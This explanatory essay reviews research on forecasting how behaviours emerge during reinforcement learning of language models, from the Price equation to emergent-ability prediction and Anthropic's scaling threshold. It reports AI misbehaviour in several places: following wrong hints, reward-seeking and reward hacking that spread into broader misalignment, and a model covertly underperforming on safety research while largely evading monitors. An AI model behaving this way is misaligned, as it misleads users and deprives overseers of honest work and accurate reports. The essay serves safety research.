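After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, and models trained without hints, showed almost no such effect. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so the models seem to have learned to follow hints only when they were more accurate than guessing. But always following hints that are right half the time is a rather poor strategy, because it gets half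 the answers wrong.

The Price equation's estimates for each update, summed over the whole run, came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy in every condition. The equation did about as well with internal traits. The team tracked 15 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base's internal activity while training it on school mathematics, and froze the layers that produce those features to keep the transmission term at zero. Over 20 updates, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

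Calculating ω requires the model from after the update, so each estimate describes a step that training has already taken and is not a forecast over 100 or 20 updates. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism. An engineer could compute an update, calculate its effect on a trait and then decide whether to keep the update, but this would give only one step of warning.

### Why the next step is easier than the next hundred

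The selection term can't simply be extrapolated, because selection changes the population it acts on. In the example with four attempts, hint-following rises by 10 percentage points in the first update. At that pace, it would reach 100% after five updates. Instead it stops at 67%, because once attempt D disappears, the three remaining attempts are all correct and the covariance is zero.

The internal features changed in a similar way. Those that correlated positively with reward at the start generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell, so the correlation measured before training predicted the direction of change fairly well. But most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving after that. Extrapolating from the first three updates would therefore have given wrong predictions for the other seventeen.

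A longer forecast also needs a rule for how the covariance will change. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* offers some hope of finding one, because it reports that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stay fairly stable during training, while reinforcement learning changes how often the model uses each pattern. If the success rates were fixed, a forecaster could measure them once and run the equations for competing strategies many steps ahead.

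Another approach is to extrapolate the model's weights instead of the trait. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds, across eight models and seven training methods, that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from one dominant direction of change in the weights. Training moves along this direction at a steady pace. Extrapolating from an early stretch of training made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. An engineer could test such an extrapolated model for unwanted behaviour before the real run reaches that point. But the reported accuracy is for reasoning, and the extrapolated model could lack a behaviour that depends on the small remaining part of the weight change.

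Rare strategies are a problem here too. If no sampled attempt uses a strategy, its estimated covariance is exactly zero, even if the strategy earns far more reward than anything else the model does.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, another framework for measuring how traits spread, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that engineers can remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. This helps engineers compare two planned runs, but it doesn't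 give the step at which either run will change strategy.

### When reward-seeking could take over

*Physics of RL* (2026) loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and then acts accordingly. Such a model may behave well in training but differently when it expects no grading, or when the grader rewards something the model's users don't want.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* supplies the underlying idea in qualitative form: a pattern of thought spreads if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage. *Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model. In each environment, meaning each type of training task, the expected reward is

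R = px + (1 − p)y,

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward in an attempt, x is its success rate when it does, and y is its success rate when it doesn't. The success rate y reflects local skill, which consists of habits that work in one environment and may be useless elsewhere. Three quantities then determine the outcome:

- The skill gap, x − y, is the advantage of reasoning about reward.
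- The learnability of each skill is how quickly it improves with practice. The model practises a skill only when it uses it, so a rare strategy improves slowly.
- Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to the others. It can differ between the two skills and the habit of reasoning about reward.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with an advantage and local skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if the model learns to exploit its reasoning about reward very quickly. Otherwise, local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and training no longer favours reward-seeking.

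Training on more environments can change whether local skill or reward-seeking wins. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about reward, and suppose these attempts succeed at a constant rate x of 80%. Other attempts succeed at a rate y, the local skill, which starts at 20%. Under plain policy gradient, y grows at a rate of y²(1 − y)². While p is small, p grows at a rate of Mp²(x − y), where M is the boost from other environments. The gap x − y, integrated over the time y takes to reach 80%, is about 3.9, so reward-seeking takes over if 3.9M is larger than the starting value of 1/p.

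With p at 0.1%, M must be at least 256. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over to other environments at half strength and local skills don't carry over at all, this takes about 510 environments. With p at 0.01%, it takes about 5,100. *Physics of RL* calls this number the critical diversity and finds that it follows a nearly straight line against the starting probability on a log-log plot. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start therefore multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor, but doesn't prevent reward-seeking.

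The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skill and learnability. These simulations assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. Both assumptions could be false for a real model.

The toy model also treats the two skills as completely separate. In practice, a model that gets better at programming would probably also get better at programming to get reward, so the skill gap would last longer. One commenter objected that the toy model has no penalty for learning a skill. Such a penalty could favour reward-seeking if one general habit replaces many local ones, or work against it if that habit achieves nothing without local skill.

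Like the formula for induction heads, the critical diversity gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings. Using it would require measuring all three quantities. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring them first in small language models that researchers have deliberately made more likely to reason about reward, and checking whether such models need less of this intervention when they train on more environments.

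### How the starting model shapes the outcome

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two strategies earn the same reward, the more common one's lead grows, so the starting probability matters even then. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores what this means for a model's intentions.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time, succeeds with good intentions 6% of the time and succeeds with bad intentions 4% of the time. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, it succeeds with good intentions 91.5% of the time and with bad intentions 7.5% of the time, so a ratio of 3 to 2 has become about 12 to 1. If the model had started with 4% good and 6% bad intentions, the final percentages would have been swapped, but the reward curve would have been identical.

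Geodesic's simulations illustrate a serious limit on forecasts from training data. Three runs with different starting intentions were indistinguishable during training, but only the one that started with mostly good intentions behaved well in new situations. No analysis of the reward curve could have told them apart. A forecaster would have to test saved copies of the model outside the training tasks, or find some internal sign of the model's intentions.

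Unequal rewards can produce a delayed strategy shift. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack earns the full reward on every task. If the hack is unlikely at the start, the model learns the honest solution first. With enough further training, it shifts sharply towards the hack.

The length of the delay follows from the equations for plain policy gradient. Once the model has stopped failing in other ways, the probability p of the hack grows at a rate of 0.4p²(1 − p)². Starting from 0.1%, p takes about 2,500 units of time to reach 10%, while the average reward rises only from 0.80 to 0.82. It then takes about 66 units to go from 10% to 90%. Counting the hacks during the long first stretch would help an engineer better estimate when the shift would come. An engineer who saw only the reward might reasonably conclude that the model had reached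 the limit of its ability.

Random sampling makes the estimate less certain. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some runs from an apparently safe starting point tried the hack early by chance and then kept it. Runs can end up far apart when the reward specifies very little. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and those ratings served as its reward. The 60 runs used the same prompts in the same order, yet the model ended up with many different personas. Some runs claimed human-like feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as deserving full marks. Half the runs worded the rating request differently, but outcomes also varied within each half. Zhong calls it a toy project, and ordinary rewards constrain a model much more.

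### Onsets in real training runs

The recorded cases in language models include both gradual and abrupt changes. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a gradual one in models trained to judge which of two responses is better. When the reward depended only on the final verdict, the judge's stated reasons matched the real differences between the responses less and less over 200 steps. Its reward for correct verdicts stayed close to that of a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons. The decline in the reasons was steady enough to extrapolate, but doing so required reference reasons to compare them with.

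Reward-seeking also seems to have grown gradually in one large run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The test measures reward-seeking directly and works on saved copies of a model, so an engineer could repeat it during a run to follow the trend, but would first have to train each copy on the documents.

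The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Under the account in *Physics of RL*, less varied training could explain the difference, but so could a smaller model or a shorter run.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest abrupt case. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests for much broader misalignment rose sharply. The rise in cheating was therefore a sign of the wider change, but not an advance warning. An earlier warning would have to come from detecting the cheating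 while it was still rare, which was feasible here because the researchers had chosen the methods and knew what to count.

The Price equation explains this case only in part. It could attribute the rise in misalignment to attempts that both cheated and showed misaligned behaviour. But many of the misaligned behaviours appeared outside the training tasks, where the model received no reward. Their probabilities changed because the same parameters control behaviour in both settings. The equation still holds there, since ω includes every effect of an update, but it can't explain why learning to cheat on a program changed other behaviour.

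In November 2026, OpenAI reported a change that is harder to classify. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so (*Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*). On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests a gradual onset, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

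OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a forecast based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have been wrong because that model had shown essentially no gap. Comparing matched tasks on saved copies of the model could have revealed the gap as it grew, but the engineers would first have had to suspect that a task's description affected how hard the model worked on it.

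## What does this allow forecasters to say about sudden new capabilities?

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to predict how GPT-6 Astra would behave is a different task from following one model through its training. Within a run, each saved copy develops from the one before, so a rare strategy or partly formed mechanism at step 5,000 can still be growing at step 6,000. A developer usually trains a larger model separately, from new random weights, so nothing inside the smaller model carries over. A plot of performance against model size can therefore show a sudden jump even if the larger model learned the ability gradually. Conversely, induction heads formed abruptly in all the models with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues followed, but comparing only the finished models would not have revealed the jump.

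### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the metric creates most of these jumps, a forecaster may be able to predict a jump using models that still fail the task.

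Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the model's loss per token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a loss of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.8), or 45%. If all ten tokens are equally hard, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token probability raised to the tenth power.

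| Relative compute | Loss per token | One token right | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test with 200 questions, the two smallest models would probably both score zero, so a forecaster would have no trend in scores to extrapolate. A forecaster who had recorded the loss of the three smallest models would see it halve from each model to the next, expect a loss of 0.2 for the fourth, and correctly predict a score of 14%.

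This doesn't work for every task. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team found that about 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remained emergent under better metrics. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they measured the probability of the correct answer. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this. If a question has four options, a model that knows the answer but hasn't learned to match it to a letter will give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. In that case, the jump is a real improvement in answering multiple-choice questions but not in knowledge.

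A smooth metric may also be unavailable or irrelevant. Measuring the loss per token requires a known correct answer, which a task such as finding a new software flaw doesn't have. An attack on software either works or fails, so someone worried about attacks will care about the all-or-nothing score even if some other quantity improves smoothly.

### Finetuning small models to predict larger ones

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict a jump while every available model still performed at chance. They found that finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in still weaker ones. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, the error it makes when predicting ordinary text, because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks.

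Their method has three steps:

1. Finetune saved copies of a small model on different numbers of examples, D.
2. For each D, estimate the emergence point E, the pretraining loss below which performance starts to rise above chance.
3. Fit the formula E = k(log D)^α + C, and extrapolate it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

For example, suppose the fitted formula is E = 1.6 + 0.1 log D. The ability then appears at a loss of 2.52 with 10,000 examples, 2.29 with 1,000 and 2.06 with 100. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could observe the ability in all three cases. With five examples in a prompt and no finetuning, the formula gives a loss of 1.76, so the next model would have to lower its loss by 0.24 before it could start to do the task.

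The team fitted the formula to copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted emergence point was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later copies of the small model to see how early they could have predicted emergence. For MMLU, they could have done so with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had used. The figure was 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made predictions across a factor of 1,000 in compute for abilities that had already risen above chance.

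An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in model size. In a further experiment, the researchers predicted that models from the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve hard programming problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of the family's largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would require about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of two to three. Testing the prediction would require a larger model trained on the same data.

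Larger models were already known to pass all four tests, so the experiments can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. They expect the method to be less effective for agents, which may have to combine many skills. A developer also needs examples of the ability, often a few hundred, so the method suits known dangers better than strategies nobody has thought of.

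### When success depends on the random seed

Even a good estimate of the emergence point may not be enough to predict what a particular model will do. Some of Zhao and colleagues' reinitialised language models succeeded and others failed under identical settings, and the team found a similar split when they varied model size. For one task, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

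There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size. Models with only one layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared quite suddenly at three layers, although most runs of that size still failed. Success can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which a typical run succeeds.

Suppose the chance of success is 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. If a developer trains one model of each size, the first success comes at one of the two smallest sizes in 24% of cases, at the third in 38% and at the fourth in 30%. In the remaining 8%, no model succeeds. Any sharp threshold on the developer's plot would be largely due to luck. Training 50 models of the smallest size would be more informative, because there is a 92% chance that at least one would succeed.

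Another experiment is closer to a strategy shift. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler, wrong rule. On sentences that distinguished the two rules, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A forecaster who looked only at the training examples could not have told which rule a model had learned.

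Snell and colleagues used one training run per model size, so their uncertainty ranges don't include this variation. But their models of three sizes behaved much alike at the same pretraining loss, so the seed may matter less on those tests, though three runs are too few to be sure. Zhao and colleagues had many runs, but only of small models or of copies that shared most of their original weights. It is therefore unclear how much the outcome of a full-scale training run depends on its seed.

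### Smooth averages in reinforcement learning

Average performance can be much easier to predict than a single ability. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to large training runs on mathematics problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the average success rate at compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, about the value for the team's own training recipe, the model has made 10% of its eventual gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid.

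The team measured success on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These forecasts of later performance are good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model smoothly for a long time.

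But forecasters can't use the curve to predict when an initial plateau will end. Well below C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so a high ceiling that is far away looks the same as a low one that is near. Suppose one run will eventually gain 36 percentage points, with a C_mid of 3,000 hours, and another will gain only 9 points, with a C_mid of 1,500 hours. If B is 2, their gains after 300 hours are 0.36 and 0.35 points, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect. Khatri and colleagues started most of their fits after about 1,500 hours, because leaving out the earliest part gave more stable results.

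The forecasts also require a stable run, and some of the recipes the team tried became unstable after about 4,000 hours. In runs with small batches, performance on other tests stopped improving while the success rate on the 1,000 problems kept rising, so a correct forecast of that success rate could be misleading about performance on the other tests.

An average can also hide a strategy shift. If a model suddenly goes from never solving 20 of the 1,000 problems to always solving them, the average rises by only 0.02, which is no more than the margin of error for the ceiling. A smooth curve may also come from a change of strategy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions and with a single training problem, benchmark performance approximately follows an S-shaped curve if the log-odds of the strategies that training favours rise steadily with the logarithm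 of compute. Under the same proof, the fitted ceiling can differ from the performance that training would eventually reach, so A isn't necessarily a firm limit on what the model can learn.

### What a developer with one large run can do

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, but it can train many small ones. Repeated small runs show how often an ability appears and how much its timing varies. Finetuning the small models can give some idea of what a model with two to four times as much compute will do. This forecast may fail if the larger model learns the ability in a different way, or learns one that none of the small models could.

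The developer should make the ability impossible to learn in some of the small runs, as in Howe's blocked networks, so that it can count false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer models would also be useful, because they scored perfectly on numbers of the length they had trained on but could never handle longer ones. For a dangerous ability, the developer could filter the relevant material out of the training data, although a model might still piece the ability together from other sources.

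During the large run, the developer should save copies of the model often enough to catch a precursor. Howe's alarm typically came 84% of the way to the transition. If a similar rule held for an ability that forms halfway through a run, the warning period would last only about 8% of the run. A developer who saved a copy after every 10% would have about a one-in-five chance of saving none during that period. The developer can also finetune each saved copy, since Snell and colleagues' method works with copies from a single run.

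None of these measures guarantees a warning, so a developer can also decide in advance to take precautions when it expects a dangerous change, rather than waiting to observe one.

### A safety threshold that Anthropic met on expectation

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline pace. AI must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

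On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" instead of observations of current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the expected course of the company's research.

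The threshold concerns the overall pace of progress rather than one sudden ability, but the reason for acting early is similar. A company can measure a speed-up only from research that has already happened. If the pace doubles and the company needs six months of results to be sure, its models will by then have made what used to be a year's progress. In its original October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

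The main objection is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. Without a published number or date, outsiders can't show that a forecast was wrong or tell whether the company's forecasts are calibrated. Research on emergence also gives little reason for confidence, since Snell and colleagues could predict new abilities across a factor of only about four in compute.

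However, waiting for observations would not remove the need for judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's models as of July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the public version of Anthropic's report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

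A forecast also doesn't need to be very accurate to justify a minor precaution. If an alarm means a one-in-six chance of a dangerous change, a precaution is worthwhile if its burden is less than a sixth of the harm it would prevent. Anthropic's plans at the threshold include keeping records of critical development work, using AI to look for security threats, and testing its models systematically for misalignment. These seem reasonable even if the forecast is uncertain, but stopping a training run would require either a better forecast or a much larger danger.

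This argument supports acting on forecasts, but it doesn't justify exempting them from outside checks. An evaluator with access to the confidential forecasts could compare them with the results once the models exist, then publish how accurate they were without revealing the details.
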